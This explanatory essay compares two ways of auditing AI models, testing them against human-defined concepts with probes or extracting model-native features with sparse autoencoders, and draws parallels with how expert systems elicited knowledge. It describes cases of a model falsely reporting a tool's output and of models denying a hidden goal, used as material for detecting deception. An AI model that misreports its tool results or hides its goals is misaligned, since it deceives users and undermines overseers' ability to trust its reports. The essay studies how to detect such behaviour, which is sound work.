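# Human-supplied concepts and model-native features in auditing AI: what the record of expert systems shows

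## Two ways to audit a model, and why expert systems bear on the choice

An audit of an AI model is an examination of whether it has properties that matter for safety, fairness or reliability. An auditor might ask whether a chatbot misleads its users, or whether a hiring model treats men and women differently. Often the auditor gives the model inputs and reads its outputs. But two models can produce the same sentence for different reasons, and an auditor can't tell from the sentence which model is honest. So some auditors also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer.

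An auditor who examines a model's internals has to decide where the concepts will come from. One way is to start with concepts that people have already defined, such as deception, and test the model for each. The other is to extract the patterns that the model itself uses and then work out what they mean. Builders of expert systems, the advice-giving programs behind the first big wave of applied AI, faced a similar choice from the 1970s to the 1990s. They could take concepts and rules from human experts or derive rules from data, and they left a long record of the problems with both approaches.

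### Activations, features and concepts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Training does not force any single number in the vector to stand for something that people have a word for, and usually none does. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual neurons tend to respond to a complex mixture of concepts.

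Peng and colleagues also distinguish features from concepts. A feature is one of the numerical values that represent an input. A concept is a quality that an input may or may not have, and that a person can describe in words. A feature is interpretable when its value tracks the presence or absence of a single concept.

A concept vocabulary is a list of concepts that people define before the audit and test the model against. A model-native feature is a pattern in the activations that a method extracts without being given a concept to look for. In Peng and colleagues' terms, concepts are inputs when auditors use a vocabulary and outputs when they extract features.

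### One false report, audited twice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the assessment published with the model, describes a test in which testers gave the model a math problem and a tool that returned the wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491, so the user got the correct answer but a false account of where it came from. An auditor could use either approach to investigate whether the model was being deceptive.

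An auditor with a concept vocabulary must first say what deception is. The usual definitions include an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish for a machine. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem by testing for something narrower, which they call a knowing falsehood: a statement that the model believes to be false. That moves the difficulty to "believes", so they define belief too. A model counts as believing something if any of these holds:

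- the preceding text contains clear evidence for it;
- the model asserts it in a neutral setting but denies it under pressure;
- the model did well in training on material that it could not have mastered without taking the thing to be true.

The report of 491 is a knowing falsehood by the first criterion, since the text included the tool's output of 492. However, the definition oddly excludes true but misleading statements, which many people would call deceptive. A true statement can also count as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false.

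Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled each by whether it contained a knowing falsehood, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations. In nearly all the training material, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so a careful reader could have caught it without access to the model. The more telling test used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though only one had it. The team removed the models' written reasoning, which left the transcripts structurally identical, so only the activations could separate the lies from the honest denials. The best probe reached an AUC of 99.5%, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest denial. At the threshold the team had set in advance, the probe caught 94% of the lies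 and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

That is a strong result, but a probe can detect only a concept that someone has thought to define and label. Applied to the false tool report, it could give the auditor a high score without showing how 491 got there.

Anthropic instead started from the model's own features. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a few features in a large set, and they looked at which features were active in the transcript. Some were related to bugs and to deception, which made the researchers suspect that the model intended to deceive. They then traced the causal links between features and found two competing mechanisms. One used the tool's output and pushed towards an answer ending in 92. The other used an answer the model had worked out while reading the problem, before calling the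 tool, and pushed towards one ending in 91. The second mechanism prevailed, and Anthropic concluded that this, rather than an intention to deceive, led the model to report the wrong number.

Deception features were also active on the words after the false report. Separately, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in plain language produced the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model did not plan to deceive but afterwards represented its own statement as misleading.

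Extraction was useful here because it is hard to imagine anyone putting "answer computed before the tool was called" on a list of deception concepts to test for. But the same case shows why a feature's label deserves some suspicion. The first features found suggested deceit, while the causal trace suggested a more mundane explanation. The label "deception" was inferred from the texts that activate the pattern most and the words it makes more likely, and it did not explain the behaviour.

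In practice auditors mix the two approaches. Anthropic also searched its extracted features for ones that matched a prepared list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated, and watched those during training. When it assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it again began with such a list, then added notable features its researchers had come across while reading transcripts. In one flagged episode the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution to the task, and nobody would have learned from the output that a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. The researchers also had to discard whole groups of flagged transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the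 concept or writing fiction about it.

The hope behind extraction goes beyond these cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, ends with the "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features, good enough to guarantee that the model will not engage in dangerous behaviours such as deception. With such a list, an auditor would not have to guess in advance which concepts matter.

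### Expert systems and the bottleneck

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define expert systems as programs that "apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, adds that the program must be able to explain its decisions in terms that a human expert can relate to. Michie writes that a program that makes good decisions but cannot explain them may be valuable, but it is not an expert system.

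Such a system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what the program knows about its field, usually as if-then rules, and the inference engine applies the rules to the case at hand. One rule from MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis, runs roughly like this:

> IF the culture came from the blood, and the organism is gram-negative, and the organism is rod-shaped, and the patient is a compromised host,
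> THEN there is suggestive evidence (6 on a scale of 1 to 10) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

"Gram-negative" refers to how bacteria react to a standard laboratory stain, and a "compromised host" is a patient with weakened defences. To determine whether the organism is *Pseudomonas*, MYCIN's engine works backwards from that conclusion, searching for rules that reach it and checking their conditions one by one. If the patient's data do not settle a condition, the engine searches for further rules that would.

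Every term in the rule is a physician's term, by design. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) made it a principle that each rule should capture a piece of knowledge meaningful to the specialist by itself. Although nobody used the phrase, an expert system therefore used a concept vocabulary.

Feigenbaum used the name "knowledge engineer", shortened from Michie's "epistemological engineering", for the person who had to get the rules out of the expert. The knowledge engineer works closely with an expert, puts the expert's knowledge into a form that a program can use, runs the program on cases and goes back to the expert when it gets a case wrong. Any procedure for drawing out knowledge in this way is called elicitation.

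Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group behind MYCIN, gave the field its name for the main obstacle when he called knowledge acquisition "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. He thought much of an expert's knowledge was private because the expert was unable, rather than unwilling, to share it, since the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Feigenbaum still believed that a patient second party could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific problems with the expert. His example was PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests. Engineers drew 55 rules for it from one specialist, using 100 patient cases and under 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the expert roughly 90 to 100% of the time.

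Michie, writing some years later, was much less hopeful. He thought at most ten expert systems were then earning money. Tests in his Edinburgh laboratory had convinced him that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. Both accounts can be right if reading lung tests is a relatively simple skill, though we can't establish that from PUFF alone.

Builders responded to the bottleneck in two ways, and Feigenbaum's memo contains an example of each. One was to improve how they elicited knowledge from experts. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis from MYCIN, a companion program called TEIRESIAS led the expert back through the chain of rules to the step that looked wrong and helped to repair it. Tom Gruber's doctoral work in the 1980s, described in the retrospective *Knowledge Acquisition*, produced a program that monitored experts at a task and prompted them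 to justify their decisions. When John Boose and Brian Gaines planned a workshop on knowledge acquisition for about 40 specialists in 1986, more than 400 people asked to attend (Gaines 2000, *Knowledge Science and Technology*).

The other response was rule induction, in which an algorithm derives the rules from examples. Feigenbaum's group built META-DENDRAL to infer, from recorded measurements of known molecules, how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer. It reproduced rules that chemists had earlier supplied by hand, and it found new ones for a family of molecules whose theory the chemists had not fully worked out. Michie argued for induction on the grounds that a master craftsman teaches an apprentice mainly by showing well-chosen examples, and rarely by reciting rules. But the induction programs he favoured needed a list of attributes, the properties that describe each example,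 and he knew of no source for that list except the expert. Experts therefore still had to supply the vocabulary, even though they no longer had to state the rules. Extracting features from a model with a sparse autoencoder goes a step further, because it needs no list of attributes.

*Knowledge Acquisition* blames the bottleneck for expert systems not becoming ubiquitous. In Gaines's less gloomy account, much of the technology became part of ordinary business software and people stopped calling it AI.

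### What carries over, and three questions to keep apart

Auditors who test for defined concepts depend, as knowledge engineers did, on people being able to say what they mean. Auditors who extract features are betting, as the advocates of induction did, that an algorithm can find regularities nobody would have thought to state. But builders of expert systems wanted a machine to do what experts do, while auditors want to know what a machine already does. If an expert system lacked a concept, it gave bad advice, and a test case could expose the gap. If a concept is missing from the auditors' list, the audit may find no problem. Auditors can, however, open up a model and experiment on it in ways nobody could with an expert.

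Arguments about either approach tend to fold three questions into one.

Feigenbaum's expert often could not state the concepts they used. An auditor may likewise recognise a misleading answer on sight but be unable to write a definition that covers the next one.

Two auditors can each have a clear definition of deception and still disagree about whether a model deceived its user. An auditor who requires an intention to mislead would probably clear Claude Opus 4.6 of deceiving its user about the tool, but one who defines deception as a knowing falsehood would not.

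Even perfect agreement among people about a concept does not show that it matches what the model uses. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a simple probe to detect deception, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated the process to see how many more directions would work. They found about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. The models may represent many kinds of deception, or one kind may leave traces in many places, and the count alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. In either case, the word "deception" did not correspond to a single direction in these models.

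The record of expert systems provides direct evidence about whether people can state their concepts and agree on them. It offers only an analogy for whether those concepts match the model, because builders could compare an expert's rules with the expert's decisions or with confirmed diagnoses, but never with the workings of the expert's brain.

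## Why experts' stated rules fell short of their own decisions

Builders of expert systems could check the rules experts gave them against decisions experts had made. In the best-known comparison, on soybean diseases, the stated rules did clearly worse than rules an algorithm had derived from diagnosed cases. Accounts differ on how much worse, and part of the gap probably had little to do with what the expert knew.

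### How engineers drew out what experts knew

*Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides elicitation methods into three families: analyzing the tasks experts usually perform, interviewing experts, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without necessarily asking about it.

Most projects began with an interview. If the expert talks about the work without prompting, the engineer learns the field's vocabulary and a rough outline of the problem, but few usable rules. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff, whose company had helped build many expert systems, considers unprompted interviews a dubious way to get rules of thumb. Engineers get more from prepared questions, such as what finding would make the expert change a diagnosis.

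In a think-aloud session, an expert works through a case while saying each thought out loud, and an engineer later breaks the recording into steps. This shows the order in which the expert looks for evidence and when they drop a hypothesis. But experts can only voice thoughts they are aware of, and they tend to fall silent when a step is quick.

In a sorting task, a method related to the repertory grid, the engineer writes the names of cases or concepts on cards. The expert sorts the cards into piles, says what those in each pile have in common, and sorts them again on a different basis. Sorting yields categories and attributes but reveals little about how the expert reasons from one to the next.

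Engineers also had experts review past cases, preferably difficult ones, and asked what they had noticed at each stage. These reviews can reveal exceptions that never arise in routine work, but they depend on memory, and people remember events as more orderly than they were.

Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of these methods in the late 1980s. Thinking aloud did poorly because it took a lot of time for what it yielded. Sorting tasks, which few engineers used, compared well with interviews and took less effort. Robert Hoffman counted the informative statements each method produced per minute and also found that contrived tasks beat the unstructured interview. These results help with planning a project, but an expert can produce many statements in an hour that still aren't enough to reproduce the expert's decisions.

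### How ID3 derives rules from examples

The alternative was rule induction. Michie describes Ross Quinlan's ID3 as the basis of every commercially viable induction system of the mid-1980s. Quinlan wrote the first version in 1978 as an exercise for a class Michie was teaching at Stanford.

ID3 takes a table of examples, each with a value for every attribute and a class, and produces a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests that ends in a class. At each branch, it picks the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty about the class. Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990), in *An overview of some recent machine learning research and applications*, name the measure of uncertainty as entropy. If a proportion *p* of the examples in a group belong to one class and the rest to another, the entropy of the group in bits is

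−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

It is 0 when all the examples belong to the same class and 1 when they divide evenly. Here are eight invented soybean plants:

| Plant | Leaf spots | Rainfall | Downy mildew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | above normal | yes |
| 2 | present | above normal | yes |
| 3 | present | above normal | yes |
| 4 | present | normal | yes |
| 5 | present | normal | no |
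| 6 | absent | above normal | no |
| 7 | absent | normal | no |
| 8 | absent | normal | no |

Four of the eight plants have the disease, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. Suppose ID3 splits them by leaf spots. Four of the five plants with spots are diseased, so that group's entropy is 0.72 bits. None of the three without spots is diseased, so their entropy is 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.72 + 3/8 × 0 = 0.45 bits. A split by rainfall produces two groups of four, one with three diseased plants and the other with one. Each has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the average is also 0.81. ID3 therefore tests for leaf spots first.

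The plants without spots need no further test. Among those with spots, rainfall separates plants 1 to 3, which are all diseased, from plants 4 and 5. But plants 4 and 5 have identical entries and different diagnoses, so no algorithm can distinguish them using this table. Somebody has to add an attribute, and the side of the leaf on which mildew grows might work, since downy mildew grows on the underside and powdery mildew on top.

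When there are many examples, ID3 builds a tree from a small working set and tests it on the rest. It then adds the examples the tree got wrong to the working set, discards the tree and builds a new one. Michie reports that a hard problem could take 19 or 20 rounds, and remarks that people are much more reluctant to give up a theory. Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, notes that a single extra example can produce a substantially different tree. This is a good reason not to treat an induced tree as a record of how the expert thinks, even when its answers are right.

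### The soybean study

Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases in Illinois, using the algorithm AQ11 rather than ID3. Metfessel and O'Rorke explain that AQ programs start from positive examples of a class and widen the description without covering any negative example. They produce if-then rules instead of a tree.

The notes for the *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the public version of the data, list 35 attributes for each plant, including the month, the rainfall, the colour of any stem cankers and the state of the roots. Most attributes have only two to four possible values. The study covered 15 diseases, using 290 plants to derive the rules and 340 others to test them. Plant pathologists made the diagnoses.

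The team based the expert rules on the pathologists' own descriptions of how they made a diagnosis. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how the resulting program, PLANT/ds, used them. Each expert rule gave 80% of the weight to significant signs and 20% to confirmatory signs. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were a date in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf. The confirmatory signs were low rainfall and a temperature at least as high as normal. If a plant had all the significant signs but rainfall and temperature were normal, only one of the two confirmatory signs was present, so powdery mildew scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program listed the highest-scoring disease first, along with any other disease that scored within 0.2 of it.

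Michalski and colleagues give these results for the 340 test plants:

| | Expert rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The first row gives the comparison of "72 percent" with "98 percent" that Metfessel and O'Rorke and others quote. The experts' rules did much better in the second row. They nearly always included the right disease in a short list, but they often failed to rank it above similar diseases.

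One reason may be that the pathologists described each disease by itself, while AQ11 looked for whatever separated it from the others. A natural description of purple seed stain, for example, is that the seeds are abnormal and purple in September or October. The rule AQ11 induced has two alternatives, and the second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of discolouration. That would be a poor way to explain the disease to a student, but the combination was evidently distinctive enough among these 15 diseases.

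Michie reports different figures: the rules of the expert, Barry Jacobsen, scored 83%, and Jacobsen worked hard to raise them to 93%. The induced rules scored over 99%, with one error in 376 plants, and Jacobsen adopted them as his own reference material. Michie credits these figures to Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), an earlier conference paper by the same group. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, also trace the 83% to that paper. The two pairs of figures therefore appear to come from different tests.

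The sets of plants differed too. Marion Edwards tried to reproduce the study around 1990, and Bloedorn passed her notes to the archive that distributes the data (*Soybean data explanation*, 1992). Edwards found that the full test file held 376 plants with 19 diseases, the same numbers Michie gives. The 1980 study left out the four rarest diseases, which accounted for 36 of the plants.

Leaving out those plants cannot explain the discrepancy, because even if the expert rules had diagnosed all 36 correctly, their first-choice score would have risen only from 72% to 74%. Either the rules or the scoring method must have changed between the two tests. Michie does not say whether a correct diagnosis had to be the first choice. The 72% and 98% figures are better to cite because the 1983 article shows how the team arrived at them.

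Part of the gap came from how the engineers built the program. They assumed the 80:20 weighting, and they chose the cut-off score and the method of combining scores by experiment, separately for each set of rules. These choices could decide a diagnosis. If the mildew in the earlier example had been on the lower surface of the leaf, powdery mildew would have scored 0.64, below the 0.65 cut-off for expert rules, and dropped out of the list. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the program also mishandled incomplete data with both sets of rules.

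The data also had problems. Edwards found 144 test plants whose stems were recorded as normal even though the plants had fallen over, and she suspected that somebody had swapped the codes for yes and no. For one leaf disease, the expert rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the induced rule, but a second file from Michalski's group matched the expert rule. If the error was in the public data, AQ11 learned it, and testing on plants from the same records then raised its score. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the expert rules even by hand, although she thought her file might differ from the original.

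The study shows that rules derived from cases can separate similar diseases better than rules that experts dictate, but it is weaker evidence that Jacobsen could not state what he knew. A better test of that would compare people's rules with their own decisions.

### Fourteen students and their lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel ran that comparison in *Classification Accuracy* (1995). They also wanted a cleaner test of induction, because AQ11 had received some of the experts' knowledge before it processed any soybean data.

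The subjects were business undergraduates. Each student read descriptions of 100 hypothetical lecturers, scored from 0 to 4 on four attributes: teaching of important concepts, teaching method, ability to interest students, and attitude towards students. The student gave each lecturer an overall grade on the same scale, then wrote rules, preferably in if-then form, to reproduce those grades. Most students spent less than 20 minutes on the grades and more than an hour on the rules. Of the 39 who graded the lecturers, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction, writing about 13 each.

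Ben-David and Mandel trained several models on 70% of each student's grades and tested them on the other 30%. They measured the mean square error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grade. The error was 0.319 for neural networks, 0.551 for a method that learns from stored examples, and 0.533 for a simple regression, which predicts the grade from a weighted sum of the attributes. The students' own rules had an error of 1.269. The neural network had a lower error than the rules for all 14 students.

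On average, the students' rules predicted the grades they gave less accurately than assigning every lecturer the average grade would have. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so assigning the average would have produced an error of about 0.98. The errors of the students' rules ranged widely, from 0.467 for the best set to 2.733 for the worst.

Ben-David and Mandel are cautious about what this proves. The task was simple and required no particular expertise, the lecturers were fictional, and the students had little decision-making experience. The students also had only one attempt at writing their rules, whereas an engineer and an expert would revise theirs for months.

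The rule format may also have mattered. Four attributes with five levels each make 625 possible lecturers. Roughly averaging the four scores is a simple policy, but it is awkward to write as 13 if-then rules. The success of plain regression suggests that many of the students were doing something like this. They may have known more about their own judgement than they could express in the format the experimenters recommended.

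Induction was not always more accurate. Metfessel and O'Rorke describe a test on credit card applications in which ID3 and the existing assessment method were each right about 80% of the time. A later program, C4, which cuts back branches that fit the examples too closely, reached 85%.

Auditors who write a definition of deception face a task similar to the students'. They could instead judge many transcripts one by one and train a probe on those judgements. The students' results suggest this would work better, since their earlier grades predicted their later grades better than their rules did. But a probe trained on people's judgements will also learn their mistakes, as AQ11 may have done with the rainfall.

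### Three explanations for the gap

Experts may not have access to much of what guides their decisions. Michie noticed that they were surprisingly confident that they could recite their rules, and he came to think this confidence was misplaced, especially for complex skills. The students fit this explanation in one respect, because they could grade a lecturer in seconds but could not reconstruct how they had done it. But they were only combining four scores, so if lack of access was the cause, it affects much simpler skills than medicine or chess.

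Paul Compton and Bob Jansen proposed a different explanation in 1990. They argued that an expert who is asked for a rule makes up a justification for their judgement, suited to the case and to whoever is asking, rather than reporting how they reached it. They drew on their experience of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests. Its rules kept growing as experts corrected them, because a reason that was good enough for one patient would turn out to apply wrongly to another.

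An expert's rule may be sound in the context that prompted it and fail elsewhere. Compton's method of ripple-down rules addresses this by preserving the context. The engineer leaves a faulty rule as it stands and attaches an exception to it. The program stores the case that gave rise to each rule, so the expert only has to name a feature that distinguishes the new case from the old one, which is much easier than explaining how to diagnose the disease.

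Some of d'Agapeyeff's observations support the same conclusion, even though he was far more optimistic about experts. He found that they held contradictory rules of thumb and did not notice until both applied to the same case. He also found that they readily admitted the logical steps in their written decisions were "a courtesy unconnected with reality".

William Clancey found a third problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules had worked well enough for diagnosis, but students struggled to understand and remember them because the reasons were missing. For example, one rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight but did not include the reason, which is that the drug stains developing teeth. A doctor who knows this may decide to accept stained teeth to treat a dangerous infection, but a program that has only the rule cannot.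 Other reasons were only implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. A rule might check that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism, but MYCIN did not record the common knowledge behind that order.

Missing reasons help explain why rules were hard to teach and repair, and why they failed in unusual cases. They do not explain the students' results, because the lecturers in the test were no more unusual than the other lecturers. Justifications made up for the occasion, or rules in an awkward format, would explain those results better.

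### Was there a bottleneck at all?

Clancey later argued, in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989), that the expert and the engineer are building a model of something in the world, such as a circuit or a disease, and that often nobody has built one before. The expert contributes observations of how it behaves. Clancey rejected the idea that experts have rules in their heads which engineers fail to get out. He called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck "a wrong and misleading metaphor" because it suggests that the concepts already exist and only need to pass through a narrow channel.

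Clancey thought of knowledge as something an observer attributes to a person to explain what the person does. On this view, experts have no stored set of rules that their stated rules could fall short of. He would judge an expert system by whether its model suits its purpose. A medical program's diagnosis, for instance, should account for the symptoms as well as name the right disease.

This changes how to interpret the soybean figures. By Michie's account, Jacobsen's rules improved from 83% to 93% when he had a program to test them with. He seems to have been improving a theory, though he may have been gradually remembering. The scores cannot show whether he knew the missing distinctions but could not state them, or had never drawn them. Clancey offers no experiment either, but his argument suggests that a single attempt at writing rules, which is all the students had, is a poor test of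 what people can articulate.

d'Agapeyeff goes further and disputes that elicitation was usually difficult. His company, Expertech, sold software for building expert systems, and by the late 1980s he could draw on experience with some 2,000 knowledge bases. He found it a mystery where the idea of the inarticulate expert had come from. With a willing expert and enough prompting, he writes, it was the knowledge engineer who became exhausted. In one early experiment, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. The results were far from complete, but the doctors managed to agree on draft rules.

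Prompting the experts was essential. According to d'Agapeyeff, nearly everyone finds it easier to criticise a rule than to create one. Expertech's engineers would draft a few rules, run the program on a case in front of the expert and wait for it to make a mistake. The expert would object, often with a rule about factors the engineer had never heard of, and the engineer would immediately put in the correction and run the program again.

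d'Agapeyeff's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he admits, and he had software to sell. So did Michie, who argued the other side and was a director of the firm that supplied Expert-Ease, an induction program. d'Agapeyeff also had a different standard of success from Michie's. He chose narrow business tasks, such as a bank's decisions on loans to farmers, and was satisfied if the program proved useful. He reports no test of an expert's rules against the expert's decisions on new cases. Even if experts stated their rules easily, the rules may have reproduced those decisions poorly, as the students' rules did.

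Expertech also used induction, though rarely to build a whole system. Its engineers showed experts the induced rules to prompt them further and to check the rules the experts had already offered.

### What induction still took from experts

Bloomfield doubted that induction avoided relying on the expert. The expert usually has to choose the examples as well as the attributes, and Bloomfield saw no reason to expect someone who could not explain their own decisions to choose a good set. An expert may also know that a factor matters without being sure how to divide it into values.

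To show how much depends on the attributes, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease the X and Y coordinates of ten points and whether each lay on the line Y = X. A person would say that a point is on the line if its coordinates are equal. The program had no attribute for equality, so it built a decision tree that divided the graph into regions labelled "yes" and "no". The tree classified the ten points correctly, but it did not express the equality rule and would misclassify many new points.

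Bratko and Michie replied that no rule, including one written by hand, can express more than its vocabulary allows. They also answered the worry about examples by pointing to the soybean results, in which an expert who could not write accurate rules had supplied good training cases.

In the soybean study, though, much expertise had also gone into the table before AQ11 started. Michalski and colleagues chose attributes that were relevant to diagnosis and that a grower could judge in the field without a microscope. They distinguished between two values only if the difference might affect the diagnosis. Quinlan's work on chess endgames also depended on attributes chosen by people. ID3 took 34 seconds to derive a tree that recognised whether one side would lose its knight within a few moves. Quinlan had needed months to write a program for the same task by hand. But the tree used 49 attributes,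 and Michie acknowledges that choosing them had taken much human work.

Michie believed that experts had no trouble saying what to measure and, if anything, named too many attributes. Extra attributes do little harm when there are enough examples. If a doctor wrongly believes that age matters to a diagnosis, the algorithm will leave age out because it does not help to separate the cases.

An algorithm of this kind cannot make up for a missing attribute. At best, it reveals that one is missing when two cases have identical entries but different diagnoses, as plants 4 and 5 did. The engineer then knows that the expert is responding to something not in the table, and has to ask what it is.

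## When experts use the same word for different things

When engineers consulted a second expert, the two experts might name the same attribute but mean different things by it, which was harder to notice than a missing attribute. Engineers could not always avoid this problem by consulting only one expert. Shaw and Gaines (1989) point out in *Comparing Conceptual Structures* that in fields such as quality control, many people each hold part of the expertise, and the purpose of the system is to bring it together.

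### Terms and distinctions

Shaw and Gaines compared experts on the terms they use and the distinctions they draw. A distinction is a way of dividing up the things in a field, whatever the expert calls it. This gives four cases:

| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same term** | Consensus | Conflict |
| **Different terms** | Correspondence | Contrast |

Conflict can do the most damage because experts may talk without discovering it. They can approve the same wording of a rule but apply it to different cases. Two auditors who agree to look for deception are in conflict if one requires an intention to mislead and the other only a knowing falsehood. Correspondence is easier to handle because a glossary can fix it. Shaw and Gaines expect contrast to make communication difficult but not to cause confusion. Their example is two mathematicians whose proofs of the same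 theorem, one algebraic and the other geometric, have nothing else in common.

### How a repertory grid exposes a conflict

To find out which case applied, Shaw and Gaines used repertory grids, a technique based on the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s. A grid is a table of things in the field, called entities, rated on attributes that the expert has named. The comparison runs as follows:

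1. The experts agree on a set of entities and on what each one is.
2. Each expert, working alone, names attributes as pairs of opposites, such as "local" and "global", and rates every entity on a scale between the two. A program prompts for more attributes where they are needed. It asked one geographer, for example, to distinguish between two versions of kriging, a statistical method for estimating values between measured points.
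3. The program takes each of the first expert's attributes and looks for the one in the second expert's grid that rates the entities most similarly, ignoring the names. A close match under a different name is a correspondence. An attribute with no close match is a contrast.
4. The experts exchange grids. Each sees the other's entities and attribute names, but not the ratings, and fills in their own. If the two sets of ratings are close, the experts have a consensus on that attribute. If not, they have a conflict.

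With 11 entities rated from 1 to 5, two experts can differ by at most 4 points on each entity, or 44 in total. Two geographers differed by a total of 4 points on the attribute "interval data–nominal data" (roughly, measurements versus named categories), so their match score was 100 × (1 − 4/44) = 90.9.

Shaw and a colleague had earlier studied three specialists in mapping techniques for geological exploration, including these two geographers. When expert B filled in expert A's grid, four of the 12 attributes scored above 80, which Shaw and Gaines count as consensus. Five scored below 70, which they count as conflict, and the other three were uncertain. The attribute "requires no model–requires model" tied for the lowest score, at 47.7. Expert A thought probability mapping required a model, and expert B thought it did not. When asked why, they said it depended on what one meant by "model".

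Two people who rated the techniques at random on a five-point scale would differ by 1.6 points on average, which gives an agreement score of 60. A score of 80 is therefore only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the experts agreed less than random raters would on whether a technique requires a model.

In the other comparison, where each expert had named their own attributes, ten of expert A's 16 had a match above 80 in expert B's grid. Expert A's "mathematically complex–mathematically simple" matched expert B's "heavy computing load–no computing load". These are different concepts, and the match shows a weakness of the method: the two attributes sort a dozen techniques in much the same way because complicated mathematics usually needs more computing. Shaw and Gaines accept that a grid only approximates a concept and that an expert may reject a match by naming another entity on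 which the two attributes differ.

They found no clear contrast between A and B, possibly because the two worked closely together. One conflict may have been temporary, since "Honours data points" scored 50 in the exchange but 86.5 in grids the experts made after discussing the first results. The study shows that close colleagues can have several conflicts without noticing, but three geographers are too few to show how common conflict is.

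### Whether experts ought to agree

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is necessary for expertise. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) summarizes his view as implying that sharply conflicting forecasts are grounds for doubting whether the forecasters are experts. James Shanteau replied in 2000 that we should expect experts to disagree because real problems are complex, uncertain, badly defined and constantly changing. In an essay on what it means when experts disagree, Shanteau says that decision researchers often seem perplexed by disagreement, although earlier writers had considered it necessary.

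Problems where nobody can check the experts' answers are often the kind Shanteau describes, yet they are also where Einhorn's test is most tempting, because agreement is the only evidence available. Agreement can also mislead, since people who trained together may share a mistake. The geographers would fail Einhorn's test on probability mapping even if they agreed on every fact about how it works.

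Non-experts also differ over what ordinary words mean. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,799 people to judge similarity, half of them comparing animals and half comparing American politicians. One question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that favours fewer groups unless the data justify more.

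They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning across the whole population. Among the roughly 100 people who judged each word, they found 5 to 13 variants for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They then estimated how many variants the sample had missed, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch.

These counts probably overstate the problem for auditors. Two people who disagree about what a finch most resembles may still pick out the same birds as finches, and labelling is more like picking out finches. More worryingly, people expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. If auditors are similar, an auditor's confidence that colleagues use "deceptive" the same way is little evidence that they do.

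### What researchers mean by deception, sycophancy and harm

Researchers who study deception in AI models disagree most about whether it requires intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts as deception any signal that leads someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the AI system, regardless of intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false.

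*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why this matters with a program that tosses two coins. The first coin determines whether the program prints that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and will not admit it. An auditor who judges only the output would call those statements deceptive, even though the program selected them without regard to what anyone would believe. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for cases where the system misrepresents what it knows, intending both to mislead and to achieve an objective.

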